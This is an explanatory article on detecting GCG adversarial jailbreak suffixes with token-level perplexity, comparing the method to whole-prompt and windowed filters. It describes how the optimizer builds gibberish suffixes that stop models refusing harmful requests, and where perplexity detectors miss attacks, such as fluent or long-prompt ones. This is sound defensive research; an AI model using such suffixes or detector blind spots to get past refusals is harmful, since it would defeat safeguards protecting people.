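# Token-level detection of adversarial prompts with perplexity and neighboring-token context

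## What is an adversarial suffix, and why can perplexity reveal it?

Token-level adversarial prompt detection is a method for finding machine-made attack text in a prompt sent to a large language model. It targets adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker adds after a request to make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. These strings are usually gibberish to a human reader. A small language model scores how improbable each piece of the prompt is, and an algorithm then marks runs of improbable pieces.

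*Token-level adversarial prompt detection based on perplexity measures and contextual information* (2025) describes the method. Its authors, from the University of Maryland and Adobe Research, are Zhengmian Hu, Gang Wu, Saayan Mitra, Ruiyi Zhang, Tong Sun, Heng Huang and Vishy Swaminathan. They posted a first version in November 2023, four months after the attack it addresses became public, and revised it in February 2024. The paper then appeared at a workshop on building trust in language models at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

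### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Whole words make a poor unit because no list of them is ever complete. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the number of distinct words keeps rising as a collection of text grows, and that languages such as Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words. With smaller units, a model can assemble an unfamiliar word from pieces already in its vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of the research on this subject uses for scoring, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page.

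At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the same textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" comes next, the model predicts again and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

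Chatbots use these probabilities to write. A detector uses them on text that somebody else has written: it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and converts it into a surprisal:

surprisal of a token = −ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Surprisal is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. In the textbook example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 nats and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand has a surprisal of 9.21. Hu and colleagues call this quantity token-level perplexity, which can be confusing because perplexity usually describes a stretch of text, not a single token.

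Perplexity in that ordinary sense is the exponential of the average surprisal. For a stretch of n tokens with surprisals s₁ to sₙ:

perplexity = exp[(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n]

When the two tokens "all the" follow the same opening, their surprisals are 0.82 and 0.26, the average is 0.54, and the perplexity is about 1.7. If a token to which the model assigned a probability of one in ten thousand replaces "the", the average rises to 5.02 and the perplexity to about 151. A perplexity of 151 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 151 equally likely tokens.

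For ordinary prose the figure is far lower. The smallest version of GPT-2 has a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, or about 3.4 nats per token. Jurafsky and Martin warn that such figures are meaningful only for a given model and a given way of splitting text into tokens. They also depend on how the text is fed to the model. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports that a larger GPT-2 scores 19.44 on WikiText-2 when the text is processed in separate blocks, and 16.44 when overlapping blocks give each token more context. A threshold tuned on one model therefore cannot be assumed to work on another.

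### How an optimizer produces gibberish

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack behind this line of research. Earlier jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, mostly took human ingenuity, but GCG automates the work. It leaves the attacker's request unchanged and adds a suffix, 20 tokens long in the main experiments. An optimizer then changes the suffix one token at a time over about 500 steps, keeping the best-scoring candidate at each step.

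The search scores each suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase instead of a refusal. Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer the request. A single suffix that they optimized against 25 harmful requests at once worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes made on open models also worked on closed ones, though unevenly. When the researchers tried several suffixes per request, they succeeded 86.6% of the time against GPT-3.5, 46.9% against GPT-4 and 2.1% against Claude 2. All of these models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

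Blocking known suffixes is a weak defense because the attack code is public and anyone with a suitable graphics processor can generate new ones. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, produced 1,407 attack prompts in 50 hours on a single processor. A defender would do better to look for a property that the suffixes share.

Suffixes found by GCG tend to be improbable text because its objective scores only the model's reply. Nothing in that objective favors a grammatical suffix over a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and stray capitals. At any point in a normal sentence, only a small part of the vocabulary is plausible as the next token, so an optimizer that selects tokens by an unrelated criterion will mostly pick implausible ones.

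Tokens drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary would have an expected surprisal of at least ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, whatever probabilities the model assigned. The minimum applies when the model gives every token the same probability, and any unevenness in its predictions raises the average. This is more than three times the 3.4 nats of Wikipedia prose, which corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 50,000 compared with 30. GCG suffixes are not drawn uniformly at random, so 10.8 nats is a reference point for how much surprisal can rise when text doesn't have to be readable, not an estimate for the suffixes themselves.

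The improbable tokens also come in a row. A rare surname or a typing error in a normal sentence has high surprisal too, but the sentence then resumes and the next tokens are easy to predict again. In a suffix, each odd token joins the context for the next one, and unrelated fragments offer little help in predicting what follows. GCG therefore leaves a run of about 20 high-surprisal tokens, and surprisal usually rises sharply where the request ends and the suffix begins.

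The model that scores the prompt doesn't have to be the one under attack. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to with some approval, and Alon and Kamfonas suggest that its predictions therefore roughly reflect what people expect text to look like. That would explain why such an old, small model can detect attacks on much larger ones. The approach depends on the attacker not caring whether the prompt is readable. Someone who writes a jailbreak by hand, or adds fluency to the optimizer's objective, can produce an attack with low perplexity.

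### Filters for whole prompts and for windows

Two simpler detectors came before the token-level method, and both use perplexity directly. In August 2023 Alon and Kamfonas proposed what amounts to a whole-prompt filter: compute the GPT-2 perplexity of the entire prompt, and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. (They soon judged the threshold alone too prone to false alarms and added the prompt's length as a second signal.)

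Days later, at the start of September, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) reported tests of their own whole-prompt filter and a windowed filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The windowed filter splits the prompt into consecutive ten-token chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the thresholds using the harmful requests in AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues had built for GCG, without any suffix attached. The whole-prompt threshold was the highest perplexity of any request, and the window threshold was the highest perplexity of any chunk in those requests.

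These filters are meant to detect only the added string that would stop the model from refusing a harmful request. They let a bluntly worded harmful request through by design, because the model itself is supposed to refuse it.

The case for windows is dilution. An average over a whole prompt mixes the suffix with everything around it, so a long enough stretch of normal text can bury it. Suppose, for illustration, that every ordinary token has a surprisal of 3.4 nats and every suffix token one of 10:

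| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in any ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token request, no suffix | 30 | 30 |
| 20-token request and 20-token suffix | 812 | 22,026 |
| 200 tokens of ordinary text and 20-token suffix | 55 | 22,026 |

In the last row, the suffix is as unusual as before, but the whole prompt scores 55, which a harmless prompt with a few technical terms could easily reach. The windowed score does not change.

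Checking perplexity in windows gives harmless text more chances to exceed the threshold, since a 200-token prompt contains 20 windows of ten tokens. Each average also covers so few tokens that a single web address or formula can fill most of a window. The best window length depends on the length of the suffix, which the attacker chooses.

### What labels on single tokens add

Neither filter was designed to identify which words triggered it. The whole-prompt filter classifies the entire text as a whole. The windowed filter can flag a chunk, but the chunk boundaries are fixed regardless of where an attack begins. With the figures above, a chunk containing the last five tokens of a request and the first five of a suffix averages 6.7 nats, and that average doesn't show that only the second half belongs to the suffix.

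A token-level detector gives each token a label or a probability of belonging to an attack. Hu and colleagues display the result as a heatmap over the text, so a reader can quickly see which tokens were flagged. A system could also delete the flagged tokens and pass on the rest, or send only the flagged passage to a slower, more careful check. Sending it to a further check fits a suggestion by Jain and colleagues, who thought perplexity filters were more useful when flagged prompts go on to other defenses than when the system discards them. Deletion is more speculative, because the experiments by Hu and colleagues measure whether the detector finds the suffix and where, but not how a chatbot responds once the suffix is removed.

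Locating the suspicious tokens matters most when the text is long and an attacker controls only part of it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies perplexity filters to emails that Gemini retrieves while carrying out a user's task, since an outsider may have planted instructions in them. Discarding a whole email over one suspicious line could remove the information the user asked for. The same report notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation and multilingual text. A reviewer who can see that the flagged tokens are a web address can quickly clear the email, but couldn't do so from a perplexity score alone.

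Applying a threshold to each token separately works badly because rare names, typing errors and the first words of a new topic all have high surprisal, so the detector would falsely mark scattered tokens in harmless prompts. Averaging over a window suppresses these false marks. For example, one token at 12 nats among nine at 3.4 gives a perplexity of only 71. But averaging also blurs the edges of an attack. Hu and colleagues still label individual tokens, but take the neighbors into account by adding a fixed penalty each time the label changes from one token to the next. Marking a lone odd word incurs the penalty twice, once before the word and once after it, which a single surprising token seldom justifies but a run of twenty usually does.

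## How does the method decide which tokens are adversarial?

The method computes a cost for every possible labeling of a prompt and outputs the labeling with the lowest cost. Part of the cost is the penalty for changing labels. The rest comes from comparing two hypotheses about each token.

### Ordinary text or random draw

Under the ordinary-text hypothesis, a token's probability is the one the language model assigns it given the preceding tokens. Hu and colleagues call this p₀. Under the attack hypothesis, an optimizer put the token there. Nobody has a good model of what optimizers choose, so the researchers assume that each of the N printable tokens is equally likely, with probability p₁ = 1/N.

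The paper doesn't give a value for N, so the examples below take it to be about 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Every token then has a surprisal of 10.8 nats under the attack hypothesis. If a token's surprisal under the language model is higher, a random draw explains the token better than ordinary text does.

The uniform assumption removes the need to collect attack strings and train a classifier on them. But it makes the test strict, since a token counts as evidence of an attack only when the language model rates it as less likely than a uniform random draw from the vocabulary would. The test also doesn't measure intent, so a software license key pasted into a prompt may fit the attack hypothesis as well as a GCG suffix does.

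### The cost of a labeling

Let cᵢ be the label of token i, with 1 for adversarial and 0 for ordinary. The method looks for the labels that minimize

total cost = Σ [(1 − cᵢ)(−ln p₀,ᵢ) + cᵢ(−ln p₁,ᵢ)] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

The first sum adds up surprisals. A token labeled ordinary contributes its surprisal under the language model, and a token labeled adversarial contributes ln N. The second sum counts the places where the label changes and charges the switching penalty λ for each. The third charges the prior weight μ for every token labeled adversarial. Hu and colleagues set λ = 20 and μ = −1 by hand for their main results. Because μ is negative, each flag earns a small discount. (The first version of the paper prints the λ term with the wrong sign, which would reward label changes. The formula here follows the revised version and the 2025 poster by Hu and colleagues.)

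The switching penalty comes from the fused lasso. *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso* (Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues, 2005) proposed this technique for regression problems whose variables have a natural order, such as protein measurements along a mass spectrum. It penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient, which pushes many coefficients to zero, and the difference between each coefficient and the next, which pushes neighboring coefficients toward equal values. In the detector, the μ term corresponds to the size penalty and the λ term to the difference penalty. The match is inexact because the detector's default μ is negative, and a lasso penalty is never negative.

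At λ = 0, the detector labels each token by its own surprisal, with no influence from its neighbors. Hu and colleagues report that this version doesn't detect attacks accurately. A very large λ forces every token to have the same label, so the detector becomes a whole-prompt filter. With μ = −1, this filter flags only prompts with a perplexity above roughly 18,000.

The language model has no context for predicting the first token, so that token's surprisal is high even in a harmless prompt. Hu and colleagues found that the detector often flagged it. They therefore set p₀ equal to p₁ for the first token, so that its surprisal favors neither hypothesis. Its label then depends only on μ and the label of the second token.

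### The rule for a span

The formula becomes easier to use when rewritten as a comparison with the labeling that flags nothing. Changing one token's label from ordinary to adversarial removes its surprisal from the total and adds ln N + μ. Call that sum θ:

θ = ln N + μ

Flagging a token therefore changes the cost by θ minus its surprisal, before any switching penalty. For a whole span of neighboring tokens, these changes add up, and the method also charges λ at each border between flagged and unflagged text. Flagging the span lowers the total cost when

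Σ (surprisal − θ) > λ × number of borders

The left side is the span's surplus. A suffix has one border, where the request ends, because nothing follows it, while an insertion in the middle of a prompt has two. With 50,000 printable tokens and μ = −1, θ is about 9.8 nats, or a probability of about one in 18,000.

The surprisals in this table are illustrative, with λ = 20:

| Span | Surplus (nats) | Switching cost | Result |
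|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word at 14 nats, mid-sentence | 4.2 | 40 | Ignored |
| 20-token suffix averaging 13 nats | 64 | 20 | Flagged |
| The same 20 tokens in the middle of a prompt | 64 | 40 | Flagged |
| 5-token suffix averaging 13 nats | 16 | 20 | Missed |

At 13 nats per token, the method flags a suffix only if it has at least seven tokens, and a mid-prompt insertion only if it has at least 13 tokens. Unlike the windowed filter, the method has no fixed window length, so it can flag a short run if its tokens are improbable enough, or a long run with a small surplus per token.

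The same arithmetic determines whether the method flags readable words inside an attack. Suppose ordinary tokens at 3.4 nats each separate two strongly improbable runs. Each ordinary token is 6.4 nats below θ, so flagging six of them adds a penalty of 38.4 nats, but joining the runs removes two borders and lowers the penalty by 40. The method therefore flags everything as one span. With seven ordinary tokens, the added penalty rises to 44.8 nats, and the runs stay separate. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that tests several perplexity measures on attack prompts, reports that the method separates request from suffix even when both contain a mix of high and low surprisals. A drawback of joining runs is that the method also flags a short harmless phrase between two odd passages.

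Flagging an entire prompt creates no borders between flagged and unflagged tokens, so λ adds no penalty. Five tokens of an obscure product code, averaging 11 nats, would not be flagged in the middle of a long question. If they were the entire prompt, the method would flag them, because even a small positive surplus is enough. Taken literally, the formula with μ = −1 flags every one-token prompt, including a plain greeting, because the neutralized token contributes −1 if flagged and 0 if not.

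The 13 nats in the table is probably too favorable to the detector. The blog post reproduces the GPT-2 perplexities of published GCG prompts with a simple simulation in which suffixes have an average perplexity of 25,000, or 10.1 nats per token. That is only 0.3 above θ, so twenty such tokens have a surplus of about 6 nats, well short of the default switching penalty of 20. The method would miss the suffix unless its last stretch was much more improbable than the rest. Lowering μ from −1 to −2 would add 20 nats, as much as the whole penalty, and the resulting surplus of 26 would be enough to flag the suffix.

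### Finding the cheapest labeling

A prompt of 40 tokens has 2⁴⁰ possible labelings, about 1.1 trillion. The method doesn't need to try them all, because the switching penalty only ever involves two neighboring tokens. It uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by extending the solutions of smaller ones. (Speech recognition has long relied on the same procedure, known as the Viterbi algorithm.)

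For each position t, the algorithm stores two numbers. One is the lowest cost of labeling the first t tokens if token t is ordinary, written δₜ(0). The other is the lowest cost if token t is adversarial, δₜ(1). Costs are again relative to flagging nothing, so the starting values are δ₁(0) = 0 and δ₁(1) = μ. Each later pair follows from the one before:

δₜ(0) = the smaller of δₜ₋₁(0) and δₜ₋₁(1) + λ

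δₜ(1) = θ − surprisalₜ + the smaller of δₜ₋₁(1) and δₜ₋₁(0) + λ

In both lines the algorithm chooses between keeping the previous label for free and switching for a fee of λ. Here are some of the values for a 20-token request at 3.4 nats per token followed by a 20-token suffix at 13, with the default settings:

| Token | Cost if ordinary, δₜ(0) | Cost if adversarial, δₜ(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutralized) | 0 | −1 |
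| 2 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 20 (end of request) | 0 | 26.4 |
| 21 (start of suffix) | 0 | 16.8 |
| 26 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 27 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 40 (end of suffix) | −20.8 | −44 |

During the request, δₜ(1) climbs until it levels off at 26.4, where switching into the adversarial label late gives a lower objective value than starting with it. Once the suffix begins, each token lowers δₜ(1) by 3.2. It drops below zero at token 27, the seventh token of the suffix, which agrees with the span rule. Change-point tests, which *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* applies to attack prompts, accumulate evidence in a similar way.

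A second pass assigns the labels, working backward from the last token. At token 40, the adversarial cost is lower than the ordinary cost (−44 against −20.8), so the last label is 1. For each earlier token, the algorithm adds λ to the stored cost of whichever label differs from the one chosen for the token to its right, then picks the label with the lower total. This keeps the label at 1 back to token 21. At token 20, the total is 26.4 for staying adversarial and 0 + 20 for switching to ordinary, so the algorithm switches, which puts the border exactly between the request and the suffix. The remaining labels are all 0.

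The backward pass matters because early suffix tokens look ambiguous when the algorithm first reaches them. At token 21, the ordinary label is still favored by 16.8 nats, and only the later tokens justify flagging it as adversarial. The detector therefore needs the complete prompt before it can assign final labels.

Both passes do a fixed amount of work per token, so doubling the length of the prompt doubles the labeling time. Computing the surprisals takes only one run of a small language model over the prompt, with no additional training.

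### From labels to probabilities

The cheapest labeling gives no indication of how close the decision was. Hu and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the detector that gives each token a probability of being adversarial. It starts from a prior, which is a probability for each labeling before the detector looks at the text:

p(c) ∝ exp(−λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| − μ Σ cᵢ)

The labels form a chain in which each one directly affects only its neighbors. Each change of label along the chain multiplies the prior probability of a labeling by e^−λ, which is about two in a billion at λ = 20. The posterior, or the probability of a labeling given the text, is proportional to this prior times the probability of the text under that labeling. That product is proportional to exp(−total cost), with the same cost as before. The lowest-cost labeling is therefore also the most probable, and the two versions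 of the detector differ only in what they report.

The method computes the probability that a single token is adversarial by adding up the posterior over all labelings in which that token is adversarial, again using dynamic programming. The forward pass has the same structure as the first algorithm, but it adds the probabilities of the two options instead of keeping only the one with the lower objective value. A backward pass then starts with the last token's probability and works toward the first token, computing how likely each label is given the label to its right. The running time is again proportional to the length of the prompt.

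The same pass also gives the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. The algorithm takes the probability that the last token is ordinary, multiplies it by the probability that the token before it is ordinary given that the last one is, and continues this way to the first token. In the illustrative example, the probability of no adversarial tokens is 98% with a five-token suffix, 68% with six tokens and 8% with seven. The first version of the detector reports no attack for the five- and six-token suffixes, although the six-token result is much less certain.

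These percentages depend on a prior that isn't a realistic estimate for real traffic. With μ = −1, each adversarial label multiplies the prior probability by e, or about 2.7. Under this prior, a 40-token prompt is e⁴⁰ (more than 10¹⁷) times more likely to be entirely adversarial than entirely clean. The surprisals of ordinary text are far enough below θ to outweigh the prior, and the detector can still rank prompts well. But a reported 8% doesn't mean that 8% of such prompts are harmless. An operator would have to check the reported probabilities against prompts of known origin before reading them that way.

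### What the "p-value" means

Hu and colleagues call the probability that a prompt contains no adversarial token its "p-value", but it isn't a P value in the statistical sense. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define a P value as the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption of the model, including the hypothesis under test, were true. One common mistake they list is reading it as the probability that the hypothesis is true. The detector's number is a probability of that kind, computed from a prior and two assumed distributions.

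The difference matters when someone chooses a cutoff. If a hypothesis is true, rejecting it whenever a valid P value is below 0.05 produces a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Flagging prompts whose posterior probability of being clean is below 0.05 doesn't guarantee that limit, and the false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower. The only way to find the rate is to run the detector on harmless prompts and count how many it flags.

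The first version of the paper gives this probability for two examples, one of which is a harmless sentence about the work of Zou and colleagues, with a value of 0.999961. For a sentence like this, the main alternative to the clean labeling is usually one that flags only the neutralized first token, at a penalty of λ + μ. That version names two pairs of settings. With λ = 10 and μ = 0.5, the probability of a clean prompt can't exceed about 1 − e^−10.5, or 0.99997, and the printed value is just below this. With λ = 20 and μ = −1, the limit would be about 0.999999994, and an ordinary sentence should come much closer to it than 0.999961. The printed value therefore almost certainly comes from the earlier settings (λ = 10, μ = 0.5), not the later defaults.

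The other example is a request with a GCG suffix, for which the probability of a clean prompt is 9.8 × 10⁻²⁸, or about e^−62. If the settings were again λ = 10 and μ = 0.5, the suffix must have exceeded θ by roughly 70 nats in total to overcome the switching penalty by that much, or by two to four nats per token over 20 to 30 tokens. With 50,000 printable tokens, θ would be 11.3, which is already above the blog post's average of 10.1 nats. Either this suffix was far more improbable than most, or Hu and colleagues counted far fewer than 50,000 printable tokens, which would lower θ and make the detector more sensitive than the worked examples suggest.

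## How well does it find GCG suffixes, and is it better than a whole-prompt filter?

On unmodified GCG suffixes, the token-level detector separates attack prompts from clean ones without error. Whole-prompt and windowed filters do almost as well on the same attack, so any advantage must come from locating the suffix or from handling prompts harder than those tested.

### Results on 214 prompts

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 107 prompts with adversarial suffixes, which they generated with GCG, and 107 requests without a suffix. The requests in both sets came from Zou and colleagues. Eight models computed the surprisals: four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The detector classified all 214 prompts correctly with every model.

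Labeling the exact tokens is harder. Hu and colleagues score this labeling with F1 and intersection over union (IoU). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that belong to a suffix) and recall (the share of suffix tokens that the detector flags). IoU is the number of flagged suffix tokens divided by the number of tokens that are flagged, belong to a suffix, or both.

| Scoring model and settings | Token F1 | IoU |
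|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, default (λ = 20, μ = −1) | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| GPT-2 124M, after grid search | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B, after grid search | 0.999 | 0.999 |

If the suffixes have about 20 tokens each, an IoU of 0.879 means two or three wrong labels per attack prompt, and 0.954 means about one. At 0.999, only a couple of labels in the entire test are wrong.

The grid search tried 41 values of λ between 0.2 and 2,000 and 21 values of μ between −5 and 5, or 861 combinations per model, and kept the one with the highest IoU. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger models' better scores to better text comprehension. Tokenization may also contribute. Zou and colleagues developed GCG on Vicuna and Llama 2, which share a tokenizer, so a Llama 2 detector may receive a suffix as the same tokens that GCG chose, whereas GPT-2 splits it differently.

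All the experiments took less than an hour in total on one NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. The smallest GPT-2 needs less than a gigabyte of memory and runs on an ordinary CPU. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a set of add-on filters for chatbots, gives a rough idea of the delay. Perplexity checks with a GPT-2 model about six times larger averaged about two seconds per prompt on a CPU and 0.12 seconds on a graphics processor, over ten prompts of 5 to 2,048 tokens.

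### How much a perfect score proves

The detector made no errors on the 107 attack prompts or the 107 clean prompts, but its true miss rate on such attacks and its false-alarm rate could each be as high as 2.8%. That is the one-sided 95% upper bound, because a detector with a 2.8% error rate would still make no errors on 107 prompts about 5% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 2.8% would be serious in practice. If one prompt in a thousand carried a suffix, the detector would raise about 28 false alarms for every real attack.

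The bound also holds only for prompts like those in the test. The clean prompts, meaning those without a suffix, were short requests in plain English, such as one for a plan to steal from a charity. A detector that never flags one-sentence English requests could still often flag pasted error logs or questions in Korean.

The tuned scores of 0.954 and 0.999 are also best-case figures, because Hu and colleagues don't describe testing on prompts kept out of the search. Settings chosen as the best of 861 combinations on the test prompts will look somewhat better on those prompts than on new ones, though the effect is probably small with only two numbers to tune. The perfect classification of whole prompts depends less on tuning, at least for the smallest GPT-2, which also achieved it at the default settings.

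Readers may also come across different results from the first version of the paper, which gave a token F1 of 0.702 and an IoU of 0.541 for the main version of the detector. That version listed the same token scores, to four decimals, for all eight models. The table was almost certainly a mistake, because models that split text differently and assign different probabilities are very unlikely to agree that closely. Hu and colleagues concluded from it that a more sophisticated model makes little difference. In the revision, they replaced the scores and reversed that conclusion for token labels, but they still recommend small models because these take little compute and classify whole prompts equally well.

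The tuned settings suggest that N, the unreported number of printable tokens, is well below 50,000. For GPT-2 124M, the search chose λ = 15.89 and μ = 0. If N were 50,000, θ would be 10.8 nats, and a 20-token suffix would have to average about 11.6 nats to outweigh the switching penalty. Some GCG suffixes are much more predictable. In the sample that Alon and Kamfonas generated, the main cluster of attack prompts starts at a perplexity of about 400. If a 20-token request at 3.5 nats per token makes up half of such a prompt, the suffix averages only 8.5 nats. The detector would miss that suffix if N were 50,000, yet it missed none of the 107 attacks. N could be that large only if Hu and colleagues happened to generate unusually improbable suffixes. A smaller N also makes the detector more sensitive to odd harmless text.

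### Simpler filters on the same attack

Hu and colleagues ran no other detector on their 214 prompts, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) cites their method but does not include it in its benchmark. Any comparison has to rely on separate experiments that used different prompts and scoring models.

Jain and colleagues tested their whole-prompt and windowed filters on GCG prompts with five chat models of six or seven billion parameters. The windowed filter stopped every attack on all five models. The whole-prompt filter did the same on four, but missed 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM-6B. The thresholds were set so that neither filter could flag a plain AdvBench request. Both simple filters would therefore also score close to 100% on a test like that of Hu and colleagues, so the token-level method's perfect prompt-level result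 is no evidence that it detects attacks better.

Both filters raised false alarms when Jain and colleagues tested them on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing chatbots. With the thresholds that produced no false alarms on AdvBench, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of these harmless prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the model that computed the perplexity, ranging from 2.7% (Falcon) to 11.1% (Vicuna) for whole prompts and from 2.5% (ChatGLM) to 16.2% (Guanaco) for windows. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one harmless prompt in ten untenable. Hu and colleagues took their clean prompts from the same source as AdvBench, so their rate of zero false alarms may predict the rate in everyday use just as poorly.

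Alon and Kamfonas tested much more harmless text, computing the GPT-2 perplexity of about 175,000 prompts from seven collections, which included reading-comprehension questions, programming tasks and real conversations with GPT-4. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every working candidate was above 200. They excluded prompts that still had the optimizer's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks, which scored below 18 because a repeated symbol is easy to predict. But the perplexities of the harmless prompts overlapped with those of the attacks, and some were ten times higher. These were mostly very short prompts, often with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

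Since the attacks were longer than most of the high-perplexity harmless prompts, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. It uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They scored it with F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision:

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
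| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Raising the threshold cannot catch more attacks, so the gain from 400 to 1,000 must come from fewer false alarms. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set and, judging from its scores, raised only about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

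This result is stronger than that of Hu and colleagues in one respect, because the harmless prompts are far more numerous and varied. It shows that a whole-prompt detector can largely avoid false alarms without examining individual tokens. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and every GCG attack was a short request with a suffix. The classifier has learned the usual length of such prompts, and an attack inside a long document would look different.

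### Why length matters

A later blog post repeated the GPT-2 measurements and explained why longer attack prompts have lower perplexity. Perplexity reflects an average over the whole prompt, so a longer request dilutes the suffix more. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the attack prompts fall along a downward line. The post reproduced this line with a simulation that uses only the lengths and perplexities of the request and the suffix. The simulation assumes, as a simplification, that the request doesn't affect the suffix's probabilities. Its points still closely overlap the measured ones, so averaging explains the pattern without any special property of adversarial text.

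The same post also used published GCG prompts of up to nearly 2,000 tokens, much longer than those of Alon and Kamfonas. At around 1,000 tokens, prompts with an optimized suffix became hard to distinguish from prompts with the harmless starting suffix.

Ordinary text quickly dilutes a suffix's effect on the perplexity of the whole prompt. For example, adding 20 suffix tokens at 13 nats to 300 ordinary tokens at 3.5 nats, roughly a page of text, raises the perplexity only from 33 to 60. Alon and Kamfonas found that the best single threshold for their data was just under 1,000. At a threshold of 1,000, a whole-prompt filter would miss this suffix if the prompt also contained 36 or more of these ordinary tokens.

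Ordinary text before the suffix doesn't change the suffix's surplus over θ, so the token-level method should flag it after 300 tokens as readily as after 20. On long prompts, the method should clearly outperform a whole-prompt filter, but Hu and colleagues didn't test this, so the claim rests only on the arithmetic.

A windowed filter also avoids dilution, as does a simpler NVIDIA check that computes the perplexity of only the beginning and end of a prompt. NVIDIA's check caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts and raised false alarms on 0.04% of a mixed set of non-jailbreak prompts. However, NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so the detection rate is weaker evidence than a result on new prompts would be. The check would also miss an attack in the middle of a text, which the token-level method and the windowed filter could still find.

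*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests of perplexity filters on attacks inside retrieved emails. A filter on the perplexity of the entire email detected 75% of gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms. A filter with 20-token windows detected 81% with no false alarms, and 90.5% with false alarms on 0.5% of harmless emails. The report doesn't specify which model's attacks the window test used, so the six-point gain is only a rough indication of how much windows help in practice.

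The token-level method's main potential advantage over a windowed filter is that it can mark a suffix's borders precisely. If 20-token suffixes come at the end of prompts and start at random positions within ten-token chunks, a windowed filter that always flagged the best possible set of chunks would reach an IoU of only about 0.88, because some chunks contain both request and suffix. With the token-level method, the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.879 at the default settings, which is no better than this maximum, and 0.954 after tuning, which is above it. A real windowed filter would probably score below its maximum, but nobody has measured how far below on the same prompts.

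### Harmless text that could still trigger it

Most of the false alarms that Alon and Kamfonas worried about came from unusual text, not from rare words in normal sentences. NVIDIA warns that its perplexity checks will produce significantly more false alarms on code and languages other than English. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can flag legitimate tokens, but they don't test it on this kind of text.

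The token-level detector may raise fewer false alarms than a whole-prompt filter. A harmless prompt with a perplexity of 1,000 averages 6.9 nats per token. If θ is 9.8, a token at that average counts against flagging, so code that is merely dense should pass. But this protection depends on N. If the true θ were 6, the same prompt would exceed it by an average of 0.9 nats per token, and the detector would flag the whole prompt.

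The switching penalty helps with isolated improbable tokens but does little about long runs of them, which can occur in web addresses with random identifiers, columns of figures and chemical formulas. For example, a 20-token identifier that averages 12 nats per token has a surplus of 44 nats when θ is 9.8. This exceeds the 40-nat penalty for two borders at the default settings, so the detector would flag the identifier even in the middle of an ordinary question, because it cannot take into account a person's good reason for pasting it.

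Very short prompts are a particular risk, since the switching penalty doesn't discourage the detector from flagging a whole prompt. Alon and Kamfonas also found the most extreme perplexities in very short prompts. Their real conversations included one-word messages such as "Hi", "Yes" and "Continue", for which ordinary perplexity isn't defined. At the default μ = −1, the token-level method would flag any of these that consist of a single token. A developer could easily fix this by exempting very short messages or setting μ to zero or above, but testing on the 214 prompts would not have revealed the problem.

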